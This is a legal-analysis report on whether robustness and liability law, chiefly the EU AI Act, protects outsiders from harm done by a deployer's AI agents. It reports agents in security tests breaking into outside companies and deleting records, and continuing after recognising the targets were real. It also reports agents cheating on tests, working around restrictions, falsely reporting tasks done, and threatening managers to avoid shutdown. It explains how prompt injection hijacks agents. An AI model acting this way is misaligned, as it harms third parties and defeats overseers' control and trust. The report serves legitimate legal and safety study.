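# Legal robustness duties and harm done by a deployer's own AI agents: EU, US and UK law

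## How can a company's AI agent come to harm outsiders?

Some laws impose a robustness duty, which requires the makers of AI systems to build systems that keep working as intended despite errors, faults and unexpected conditions. In its broad sense, the duty also covers resistance to deliberate attack, which the European Union's AI Act calls cybersecurity. The AI Act, a regulation in force since August 2024, applies its robustness duty to high-risk AI systems. These are systems for listed uses, such as education or the administration of justice, and certain products and safety components that EU safety law already covers.

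The Act was drafted before AI agents were widely used. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that rules of this type are based on the assumption that a system is fairly static and affects the world through a human user. An agent acts directly and can do damage on someone else's computer. Does a duty to make the agent robust help the computer's owner, and if not, does any other law in the EU, the US or the UK?

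### Agents and the companies behind them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools such as a browser, email or code, with little human involvement. The user sets the goal and the agent chooses the means. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) calls this goal autonomy for the human and solution autonomy for the machine. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives a working description in which an agent breaks a goal into sub-tasks, uses outside software, carries out intermediate steps without approval for each one, changes things outside itself, and adjusts its plan based on the results. The agent's ability to change things outside itself matters most for outsiders, because it includes sending emails, making payments and editing databases.

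*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Six of the business platforms let companies set up agents that start work when an email arrives or a database entry changes, and then run with no person taking part, so an agent can be running unwatched even when it is set up normally.

The AI Act has no separate legal category for agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help pages for the Act, states that the existing definitions cover them. An agent is normally an AI system built on a general-purpose AI model, one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

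Three kinds of company can be involved in making and using an agent. The *model developer* trains the general-purpose model. The *provider* builds the agent as a system around that model and supplies it under its own name. The *deployer* uses the agent under its own authority. "Provider" and "deployer" are the Act's terms, and the definition of "deployer" in the European Commission's *Article 3* excludes anyone who uses a system for personal, non-professional purposes. An *outsider* is a person or organisation harmed by an agent that it neither supplied nor used.

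Reed and colleagues use "deployer" differently from the Act, which can confuse anyone who reads further. They apply it only to the business in the middle that adapts a model for a particular use, and they call the Act's deployer the "user". They call the outsider the "recipient".

One company can hold several of these positions at once. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study that assigns the Act's roles to the parties in recorded AI incidents, counts a provider testing its own system before release as that system's deployer. It is also common for the model and the agent to come from different companies. In that case, Nannini and colleagues point out, EU law regulates the model and the agent separately, and the two companies owe different duties. Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so many providers depend on a model they did not train.

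Under this division of labour, model developers know how their models tend to fail but not what people will use them for, while the businesses using an agent know the task but may never hear of the failures. Policy researchers at Interface, in *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), call the result the "many hands" problem, because an injured party may struggle to prove that any particular contributor caused the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise lists the spread of responsibility among the reasons it is unclear whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI.

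The outsider usually knows the least about what happened. For 21 of the 30 agents in their index, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI, and six present themselves to websites as ordinary browsers. A business that finds its records deleted may not learn that an agent deleted them, let alone whose agent it was.

### Three routes to harm

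An agent can harm an outsider's property or finances in three ways, which differ in who, if anyone, wanted the harm. A *hijacked agent* follows an attacker's instructions instead of the deployer's. An *agent misused by its deployer* harms the outsider because the deployer or its staff deliberately directed it to. An *agent acting on its own* harms the outsider while pursuing its task, without anyone having told it to cause harm.

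Existing classifications group these harms differently. Gardhouse and colleagues class both hijacking and deliberate use for harm as "misuse", and treat an agent's own mistakes as a performance problem. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry body of large AI developers, groups hijacking with accidents as "agentic security" and excludes attackers who use their own agents. It defines the accidents it covers as accidental harms "to users", which leaves out outsiders, although many of the precautions it recommends would help them too.

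**Hijacking** usually works through prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, such as a web page or a document, and the agent follows them. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that a language model receives the provider's standing instructions, the deployer's request and the contents of whatever the agent has just opened as a single stream of text. The model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from that stream, and it enforces no boundary between commands and data. For example, if a job candidate hides a sentence asking for approval in a CV, a model scoring the CV for a recruiter may act on that sentence.

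For years, databases had a weakness that looks similar, called SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a command. Engineers were able to fix it because a database engine processes commands and data differently, so a programmer can force an input to be treated as data. Language models have no such separation. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training a model to give priority to its proper instructions, or by adding filters that look for attacks. David C thinks it very possible that nothing will ever remove the risk entirely, and suggests that a business unable to tolerate the remaining risk should perhaps not use a language model for the job.

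On this account, a better comparison is the "confused deputy", a program with wide privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using them on their behalf. Seen this way, an attacker who hijacks an agent gains whatever access the agent has, so its permissions matter as much as the model does. The Frontier Model Forum notes that an injection with limited effect in a tightly confined agent could cause unauthorised changes to other systems in an agent with broad access and stored passwords. An outsider whose system accepts one of those passwords is exposed through an agent that it did not choose and cannot inspect.

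**Misuse by the deployer** occurs when the deployer asks the agent to do something wrongful and the agent does it. This requires no technical weakness. Agents make misuse easier because they let people with modest skills carry out intrusions that once took expertise. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but Gardhouse and colleagues observe that such safeguards work best against a single, plainly harmful request. They work much less well when the harm emerges from a long sequence of steps that each look like routine office work.

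**An agent acting on its own** may understand its goal but choose harmful means of achieving it. Gardhouse and colleagues cite an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in a simulated office, where an agent found that managers planned to shut it down and threatened to reveal personal information unless they relented. Most cases will have more ordinary causes, such as a vague instruction or a small error early in a task that compounds over later steps. Interface asks whether the person giving a vague instruction was careless not to be clearer, or the developer was careless not to build an agent that copes with ambiguity.

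Some cases do not fit neatly into one route. A forged invoice with no hidden command can still lead an agent to do damage, because the agent treats a false statement as true. A manager who orders a result "whatever it takes" has not quite ordered the harm, but is not innocent of it either. Facts like these will matter more in court than the route a case is classified under.

### A worked example

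A logistics firm, the deployer, runs a purchasing agent that orders packaging, fuel and haulage. A provider built the agent on a model trained by a separate model developer, and sells it under its own name. The common business agents that Nannini and colleagues catalogue include similar ones, which read invoices, check them against purchase orders and trigger payment.

The agent consults shipping forecasts to plan its purchases. One of the firm's business customers publishes its forecasts on an online portal. The customer lets the firm's staff read them but has never allowed anyone at the firm to alter or delete anything. The agent enters the portal and deletes records. The customer loses €300,000 in interrupted business and repair work. The portal also held the personal files of a private individual, who spends €1,500 recovering them.

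Both the customer and the individual are outsiders, since neither supplied or used the agent. The customer's freight contract with the logistics firm may or may not deal with this sort of damage, while the individual has no contract with the firm, the provider or the model developer.

In the *hijacking* variant, the agent opens a quotation that appears to come from a supplier but contains an attacker's hidden instructions. The agent follows these instructions and enters the portal. Nobody at the firm intended or knew about this, and the attacker is probably beyond the reach of any claim.

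In the *misuse* variant, a manager at the firm is in a dispute with the customer about late deliveries. The manager tells the agent to log in to the portal and delete the evidence held there, and the agent does so without a fault.

In the variant where the agent *acts on its own*, an employee asks it to clear all mismatches between the firm's orders and its customers' forecasts by morning. The agent finds that it can remove the mismatches by deleting the customers' forecasts. Nobody suggested this, and no attacker was involved.

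### Regulators, courts and the gap between them

Two kinds of law are relevant to these events. In the first, which includes robustness duties, the state sets rules for how companies must build or run their systems, and a regulator enforces them. The regulator may act before any harm occurs, by requiring tests or keeping a product off the market, or afterwards, usually with a fine. A fine does not in itself compensate the victim. Reed and colleagues add that this kind of regulation assumes that a company can foresee and control the risks of its activity, and an agent that chooses its own means weakens both assumptions.

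The second kind is liability, the responsibility to compensate someone for harm. Liability can arise under a contract, but the person whose files were lost has no contract and must rely on tort law, which lets injured people claim from those who wronged them.

Its most general rule is *negligence*, which makes a party liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care where it owed a duty of care. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, a law firm's note on English law, lists the elements as a duty of care, a breach of it and resulting harm, which the claimant normally has to prove. Much depends on whether a reasonable person would have foreseen harm of that type. According to Interface, courts deciding what care was reasonable look at industry practice, technical research and applicable legal requirements, so a robustness duty that a victim cannot enforce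 directly may still help to show that a company was careless.

*Strict liability* applies whether or not the defendant was careless. Legislators and courts keep it for particular situations, such as abnormally dangerous activities. If no one can fully prevent prompt injection, a firm may take every reasonable precaution and still have its agent hijacked. The victim would then bear the loss under negligence law, whereas the defendant would bear it under a strict liability rule, if one applied.

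A further obstacle is that many liability rules exclude *pure economic loss*, meaning financial loss that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. In the example nobody is hurt and no machine breaks, so recovering much of the €300,000 may depend on whether a court regards deleted records as damaged property.

Legislators wrote robustness duties to protect AI systems from bad inputs, failing components and, in the broad sense of robustness, attackers. It is unclear whether these duties also protect outsiders from the systems. They largely would in the case of the hijacked purchasing agent, because an agent that resists the hidden instructions also leaves the portal alone. But under the manager's order, a more robust agent would delete the evidence more reliably. The agent that deletes records to tidy up a mismatch is the hardest to classify. Few people would say it was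 working as intended, but no component failed and no one attacked it. Gardhouse and colleagues read the AI Act as concerned mainly with technical faults, which leaves the pursuit of goals by unintended means largely outside its scope.

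## What do incidents and tests show about prevention?

In the best-documented break-ins by AI agents in 2026, the agents were acting on their own. Most of these cases happened while an AI company was testing its own model, which made it the model developer, provider and deployer at once. The logistics firm with its purchasing agent is in a different position because it uses a finished product with the provider's safeguards switched on. The test cases are still useful for judging that firm's conduct, because the AI companies have published in unusual detail what the agents did, what warnings came beforehand and how long the victims waited to be told.

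### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security weaknesses, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than its customers' versions have. The agents were looking for answers to the test. There was no attacker, and nobody told them to go near Hugging Face.

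According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also stored stolen material in a user's account on another company's service, which OpenAI does not name, and took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running.

A court asking what OpenAI should have known would look at the two months before the break-in. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the security test and decided that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July staff found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July, and by 11 July agents were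 inside Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of the early signals.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the incident had affected its data. OpenAI did not connect the break-in to its own agents until 20 July, when it told Hugging Face. It made its involvement public on 21 July.

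Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour over six days at OpenAI's premises for the evaluator METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents were on the message board between 7 and 13 July, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). The agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. OpenAI limited the review to those dates, so what is known about the warnings in May and June comes largely from the company's own account.

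The logs would be valuable evidence. In one passage that OpenAI published, an agent describes Hugging Face as a third party and the attack as "arguably unauthorized", then continues because of its goal. The passage suggests that a person reading the logs, or a program scanning them, could have caught the problem while it was happening, though it does not prove intent in the way a manager's email would. OpenAI concludes in its technical report that the guardrails on its commercial systems would have flagged the activity as unsafe.

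### Similar failures at Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published in July, describes three break-ins the company found among 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's September assessment adds a fourth, from January 2026. An outside testing firm had built all four exercises. The prompts stated that Claude, Anthropic's model, had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

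One of these cases is close to the worked example. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional target because they had the same name. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. It acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real, but carried on. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. One belonged to a security company, and the agent then entered that company's database. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated company's application but stopped once it identified the target as real in its reasoning. Its stopping may have been luck, because the model usually continued when Anthropic re-ran it from points in the same log.

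Anthropic told the first three victims on 27 July, although the earliest incident was in April. Neither of the two it managed to reach had noticed anything. A victim that hasn't noticed an incident cannot bring a claim until the deployer chooses to tell it.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the agents had apparently mistaken the real internet for a simulation. In September it found that the models had read the evidence selectively, in favour of continuing, and had pursued their task recklessly. A claimant who settled in August would have relied on an explanation that the company has since largely withdrawn. In the September assessment, Anthropic also notes that it had described milder forms of both tendencies in earlier system cards, the test reports that developers publish with their models.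 This would help a claimant argue that the harm was foreseeable, though Anthropic could answer that its tests before release had given no warning of anything so severe.

Meta confirmed on 5 August that one of its models had broken into another company during a security test (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). The model was Muse Spark 1.1, which Meta had released the month before (SiliconANGLE, *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test*, 2026). A source cited in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* said the model had changed the victim's internal systems. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the testing firm it used, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026).

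Irregular, which had also run Anthropic's exercises, ran the May test in which Google's Gemini models entered three companies' servers. Kerns (2026) writes in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information. Google learned of the break-ins at the end of July and saw no need to disclose them publicly, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). It confirmed them only in September, after a press report.

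The contractor's role makes it harder to say who the deployer was. Irregular built the environment and made the error that Meta describes, while the AI companies supplied the models and removed the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that either side could have taken measures such as validating internet access before the test and monitoring the test live. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions another incident in which the deployer is easier to identify. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, was the deployer rather than Anthropic. It deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own test, and the model took unauthorised actions online.

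In October Anthropic disclosed incidents from outside its security tests. It had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July the model submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide through a public form on a Philadelphia police site. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them in October, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The site had marked the tip as spam, so the harm was slight.

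Anthropic describes most of the behaviour it disclosed in October as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot finish a task. The purchasing agent that deletes forecasts to clear a mismatch would fit that description.

### A misused agent and a hijacked one

The espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 was deliberate misuse. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude, a released product, against about thirty organisations and got into a few. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025, then closed the accounts and notified affected organisations over the following days. The attackers were the deployers, so there was no careful business between the model developer and the victims. Anthropic's *Detecting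 and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further operations, including cyberattacks and fraud, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

In February 2026, the hijacking of an AI agent affected outsiders through Cline, a company that makes a coding tool. Cline used the agent to sort problem reports that the public filed about its software. According to the security researcher Adnan Khan, an attacker hijacked the agent by prompt injection and obtained credentials for publishing Cline's software. A tampered version then appeared, which installed an unrelated agent program on the computers of people who downloaded it. It was downloaded about 4,000 times in the roughly eight hours before Cline withdrew it. Those people were Cline's customers, but they were outsiders with respect to the sorting agent because they neither supplied nor used it. Khan had reported the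 weakness to Cline at the start of January and published it about a week before the tampered release, which would give a claimant very clear evidence that Cline had been warned.

### How well do the defences work?

Researchers have measured prompt injection more than any other route. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. The 41 scenarios covered coding, operating a computer and using other software tools. Some attacks succeeded against every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts.

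An attacker with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt can improve the odds by trying again. If each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Real attempts are not independent, so this is only a rough guide. To judge the risk, a deployer needs to know both the success rate per attempt and how many attempts an attacker can make. If a purchasing agent opens every quotation sent to a public address, attackers can make as many attempts as they like.

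Defences lower the rate of successful attacks. When Anthropic tested a browser agent on 123 cases in August 2025, its safeguards cut that rate from 23.6% to 11.2%. By November 2025 it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model with improved safeguards, on a different test, and still called the remaining risk meaningful. Such results depend heavily on how hard the attacker tries. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with attacks designed for each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original tests. If a provider has tested only against a fixed list of known attacks, its results are therefore weak evidence that its agent would resist an attacker who adapts.

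These findings fit David C's view, in a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection. The post recommends reducing both the likelihood and the impact of an attack, with controls outside the model that limit what the system can do after a successful injection.

There is less evidence about agents acting on their own. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, and the same model took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models' reasoning always stated first that the environment was a simulation, which was true this time, so Anthropic is cautious about what the figures imply for real systems. The comparison suggests at least that a developer can reduce this behaviour substantially without eliminating it.

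Anthropic also ran its monitoring tools over the logs of the three incidents it had studied in depth. The filters shipped with its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three, and those in its coding product would have blocked two. A separate monitor that reads the model's written reasoning after the event missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning contained firm claims that nothing was real. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the researchers interviewed about the OpenAI case likewise doubt that better security controls alone will prevent a repeat.

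All these results come from developers' tests or contests between specialists. *Agents of Chaos*, a study that Shapira and colleagues published in February 2026, tested agents in a setting closer to office life. The team gave agents email accounts, a chat service, file storage and the ability to run commands. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks interacting with them, some trying to help and some trying to cause trouble. The eleven cases include agents that obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and took destructive actions on the systems they ran on. In several cases an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed otherwise, so a firm that relies on its agent's own reports may not learn that the agent has deleted a customer's records. The study is a collection of cases and does not measure how often such failures happen.

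### Who can take which precaution?

Some of these precautions are in the deployer's hands, while others need access to the product's code or to the model's training.

| Precaution | Deployer | Provider | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting permissions | Chooses which accounts and rights the agent gets | Builds the controls and sets the defaults | Little influence |
| Isolating the agent from other systems | Decides where it runs and what it can reach | Builds the isolation into the product | Only for agents it runs itself |
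| Requiring human approval | Decides which actions need it and who gives it | Builds the approval step | Little influence |
| Logging and monitoring | Keeps and reads the logs, and reacts to alerts | Makes the agent's actions recordable | Can watch for abuse where it hosts the model |
| Filtering out attacks and harmful actions | Leaves the filters switched on | Adds filters to the product | Supplies filters with the model |
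| Training the model to resist injections and to stop when blocked | Cannot do this | Can choose a better model, or adapt one where the developer allows it | Does the main training |
| Testing before release | Can run a trial with harmless data | Tests the whole agent | Tests the model |
| Stopping misuse | Supervises its own staff | Can suspend a customer | Can suspend a customer or a provider |

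In the worked example, the most effective precaution is for the logistics firm to connect the agent to the customer's portal through a read-only tool. The agent then cannot delete records through that tool, whether an attacker, a manager or its own reasoning leads it to try. The precaution fails if the agent can also open the portal in a browser with an employee's password, or if the manager can change the setting. The customer could also have helped by denying the firm's staff accounts permission to delete records.

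Human approval would probably stop the deletion in two of the variants, if the approver reads the request. It doesn't help when the manager who ordered the deletion also approves it. Training against prompt injection helps only when there is an injection. Logging may come too late to save the records, but it lets the firm stop the agent sooner, restore what it can and tell the customer whose agent deleted them.

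The provider and the model developer control most of what the deployer cannot see. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks its agents discussed on the message board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. A logistics firm could not discover that its agent's model had learned to respond to impossible tasks by looking for workarounds. The model's developer can discover this and train the model to give up and report the problem instead.

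### From measurements to legal standards

After the disclosures of July to October 2026, an AI company that tests agents without safeguards would struggle to argue that it did not foresee a break-in at an outsider's systems. A logistics firm could argue this more plausibly, because Anthropic considers the conduct in its four security incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the agent to attack anything. The false police tip weakens that argument a little, since it came from a task unrelated to hacking. Hijacking is the easiest variant to foresee, because a national authority has publicly warned about prompt injection.

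A successful prompt injection does not by itself prove that the deployer was careless. But a deployer that knows the model will sometimes fail has more reason to limit the damage, and restricting permissions costs far less than training a model. A firm would find it hard to defend giving its agent permission to delete data when the agent only needed to read it.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" regarding errors, faults and inconsistencies. Given the test results so far, that cannot mean infallible. The standard also cannot stay fixed, because newer models show in 30% of runs the behaviour that an older model showed in 80%. Much depends on whether "possible" refers to the model alone or to the whole system, since a provider may be unable to improve the model it buys but can almost always release the agent with fewer permissions.

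## Does the EU AI Act's robustness duty protect outsiders?

The wording of the AI Act makes it fairly clear that "possible" refers to the whole system, not just the model. Article 15, which contains the robustness duty, applies to high-risk AI systems, and a model is only one part of a system. A provider that could have released its agent with fewer permissions therefore cannot simply blame the model it bought. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, warn that applying the duty to whole systems may be difficult in practice, because technical research on robustness mostly concerns models.

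It is less clear whether the duty helps outsiders. That depends on what Article 15 requires an agent to withstand and on whether the agent is high-risk. The logistics firm's purchasing agent probably isn't high-risk, so its provider would owe no duty under Article 15 in any of the three variants. The analysis below assumes that it is, because the same wording applies to agents that clearly fall under the duty, such as those that screen job applicants.

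### What Article 15 requires

Paragraph 1 sets the general requirement that high-risk systems reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle.

Paragraph 4, on robustness, requires systems to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its environment, "in particular due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems". It suggests methods such as backups and fail-safe plans.

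Paragraph 5, on cybersecurity, requires systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. It omits the words "as possible", but it does not require perfection either, because the technical solutions need only be appropriate to the circumstances and the risks.

Nannini and colleagues cite the cybersecurity rule as Article 15(4), its number in the Commission's original 2021 proposal. In the enacted text, as given in the European Commission's *Article 15*, paragraph 4 is the robustness rule and paragraph 5 is the cybersecurity rule. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended much of the Act in July 2026, left Article 15 unchanged.

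According to Nolte and colleagues, the AI Act's paragraphs on robustness and cybersecurity both aim for a system that performs consistently, but robustness protects against unintentional threats and cybersecurity against deliberate ones. They call this division artificial because an older EU law, the Cybersecurity Act of 2019, includes both accidents and attacks in its definition of cybersecurity. They are concerned that certificates issued under the older law may not match the AI Act's requirements.

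The older definition also covers outsiders, since it describes cybersecurity as protecting systems, their users and "other persons affected by cyberthreats". If a court reads "cybersecurity" the same way in Article 15, making an agent secure includes protecting the people whom an attacker could harm through it.

### The attacker's hidden instructions

An attacker who hides instructions in a quotation fits paragraph 5 well. The attacker has no authority to direct the agent, and the instructions change what the agent does. They work because a language model does not reliably separate commands from data. Paragraph 5 includes "model flaws" among the problems that technical solutions must address, so a provider would have only a weak argument that this is not a vulnerability of its particular system because all language models share it.

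The rest of the paragraph's list suits agents less well. It includes attacks that tamper with training data or pre-trained components, attacks on confidentiality, and inputs designed to make the model "make a mistake". Much of this vocabulary comes from research on models that classify or predict. Nolte and colleagues give a standard example in which an attacker changes a few pixels in an image and the model's output changes significantly.

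A hijacked agent may make no mistake of that kind, because it can read the hidden instruction correctly and carry it out competently. The damage depends on the agent's tools and permissions, which the list does not mention. A forged invoice with no hidden command arguably fits the list better, since it leads the model to treat false information as true. Gardhouse and colleagues, who treat hijacking as a form of misuse, find that relatively little of the Act deals with malicious misuse as a whole.

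Paragraph 5 probably still covers prompt injection despite these gaps. Its list only states what solutions must include "where appropriate", so it is not exhaustive, and the general duty in the paragraph's first sentence does not depend on the list.

The Act requires measures to prevent, detect, respond to and control for attacks. A provider that cannot stop every prompt injection must therefore still consider how to limit the harm from a successful one, for example by giving the agent read-only access to the customer's portal.

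The Act requires solutions appropriate to "the risks", which should include risks to people outside the firm. Article 1 aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights against the harmful effects of AI systems, and the Act's scope expressly includes affected persons in the EU. A provider could argue that it only has to protect the agent's own performance. That reading is hard to reconcile with the Act's purpose, because the provider could comply by detecting the hijacking, shutting the agent down and restoring it, even if the customer's records were already gone.

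### The manager's order

Paragraph 5 is much harder to apply to the manager who tells the agent to delete evidence. A deployer by definition uses the agent under its own authority, so it would be strange to call the deployer an unauthorised third party when one of its managers uses the agent on its behalf.

However, a deployer is arguably a third party too. Article 25 sets out when another company takes over a provider's obligations, and the *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe it as applying to "distributors, importers, deployers or other third parties", which treats a deployer as one kind of third party. This makes sense from the provider's position, and a deployer that breaks the provider's terms of use is arguably also acting without authorisation.

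Even so, paragraph 5 applies only if someone exploits a vulnerability. In the example, the manager gave an ordinary instruction and the agent followed it, so paragraph 5 probably does not apply. The case for applying it would be stronger if the agent had first refused and the manager had then tricked it with a false story, because that would exploit a weakness in its safeguards. It would be stronger still if the manager had also been acting against the firm's orders.

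Paragraph 4 is no easier to apply. The order came from interaction with a person, but it was not an error or a fault, and the agent did what its user wanted.

The Omnibus shows that legislators can address misuse by deployers explicitly. It bans the sale of AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent. The ban extends to systems not designed for that purpose if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable safety measures. The provider must take foreseeable misuse into account when judging those measures. A separate rule bans deployers from using any system to produce such images. Both have applied since 2 December 2026. Article 15 contains no comparable rule on deliberate misuse by a deployer.

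### The agent's own bad choice

The agent that deletes forecasts to clear a mismatch is not under attack, so its provider's duty depends on paragraph 4. The Act doesn't define "error" or "fault", so it is unclear whether either word covers a harmful choice of method.

On a narrow reading, it is not. Errors and faults go wrong in or around a system, and a resilient system keeps performing despite them. Nolte and colleagues describe both paragraphs as requiring resilience against disruptions of performance. Nothing disrupted the purchasing agent, which received a task, found a method and finished by morning. The backups and fail-safe plans in paragraph 4 also seem better suited to failing components than to poor judgement.

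Gardhouse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by examining how the Act deals with agents that perform tasks unreliably. The Act relies on accuracy, consistency and robustness, and they consider all three conceptually unsuited to agents, although robustness comes closest to fitting.

A broad reading draws on recital 75. Recitals, the explanatory statements at the start of an EU law, are not strictly binding, but Nolte and colleagues observe that the EU's Court of Justice has given them great weight. Recital 75 describes robustness as resilience to "harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour" resulting from limitations in the system or its environment. It adds "unexpected situations" to the errors, faults and inconsistencies named in paragraph 4, and suggests mechanisms that safely interrupt a system operating outside "certain predetermined boundaries".

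On this reading, deleting another company's records is harmful behaviour, and the agent's failure to recognise that the records were off limits is a limitation of the system. The 2019 ethics guidelines that served as the Act's conceptual basis support this reading. According to the guidelines, as quoted by Nolte and colleagues, technically robust systems should minimise unintentional harm and prevent unacceptable harm, as well as behave as intended.

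Paragraph 4 offers some support in the worked example. A mismatch between orders and forecasts is, in the ordinary sense of the word, an inconsistency in the environment where the agent operates, and the agent responded to it destructively. A person gave the vague instruction, and the agent caused the damage by interacting with another system.

The Omnibus does not resolve the question. Its recital 37 states that the requirements for high-risk systems address "unpredictable model behaviour", which seems to cover an agent acting on its own. But the recital lists "poor robustness" as a separate risk, so the legislators may have thought another requirement, such as risk management, deals with unpredictable behaviour.

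The broad reading is more convincing when an agent crosses a limit that the provider set, or plainly should have set, because the mechanism in recital 75 would have stopped it. Much of the "persistence" that Anthropic reported would fit this description. The reading is less convincing when nobody could have defined the limit in advance. A duty to prevent every undesirable act would require the provider to guarantee the agent's good judgement, and the words "errors, faults or inconsistencies" do not easily support a duty that broad.

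The problem will not arise in some cases because the agent also made an ordinary mistake. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model mistook a real company for its fictional target, which is an error on any definition. The provider could still dispute that this mistake caused the harm, since the model continued after recognising that the company was real.

### Someone else's agent as the attacker

Article 15 can also protect an outsider that uses its own high-risk system. Suppose the logistics firm's customer ranks job applicants with such a system, and the purchasing agent gets into that system and changes the rankings. The ranking system's provider then owes the duty. Can the purchasing agent, or the firm behind it, be the "third party" in paragraph 5?

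If the manager ordered the intrusion, the firm is an unauthorised third party that used an agent as its tool. If an attacker hijacked the agent, the attacker is the third party. The case is again difficult if the agent acted on its own. An AI agent is not a legal person in EU law, so it is doubtful that it can be a "party", and nobody at the firm attempted anything. A court could still attribute the agent's attempt to the firm that set it to work.

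Paragraph 5 should apply even without malice. The article uses the word "unauthorised", and a stray agent can be unauthorised without being malicious. The recital on the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, also uses "unauthorised" in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Recital 76 refers to "malicious third parties", as do Nolte and colleagues when describing paragraph 5, but a binding article takes precedence over a recital.

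Paragraph 4 offers a simpler route because it covers faults arising from interaction with "other systems", even when there is no attacker. The provider of the ranking system should therefore prepare for interference from other companies' agents, whatever the cause.

This duty gives the customer only limited protection because it applies to the supplier of the customer's system, not to the logistics firm or the provider of its agent. It also does not cover the portal in the worked example, which is an ordinary database and not a high-risk AI system.

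### Can risk management fill the gap?

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage the system's risks throughout its life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluate them, adopt measures against them and test the system. These duties apply whether or not an error, a fault or a third party is involved.

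Article 9 therefore fits an agent acting on its own better than Article 15 does. The employee who asked the purchasing agent to clear mismatches was using it for its intended purpose, and Article 9 starts with the risks of intended use. After the incidents of 2026, a provider would struggle to call destructive workarounds unforeseeable. The provider would have to ask what else the agent might do to make two sets of records agree, and whether the agent needs permission to delete anything.

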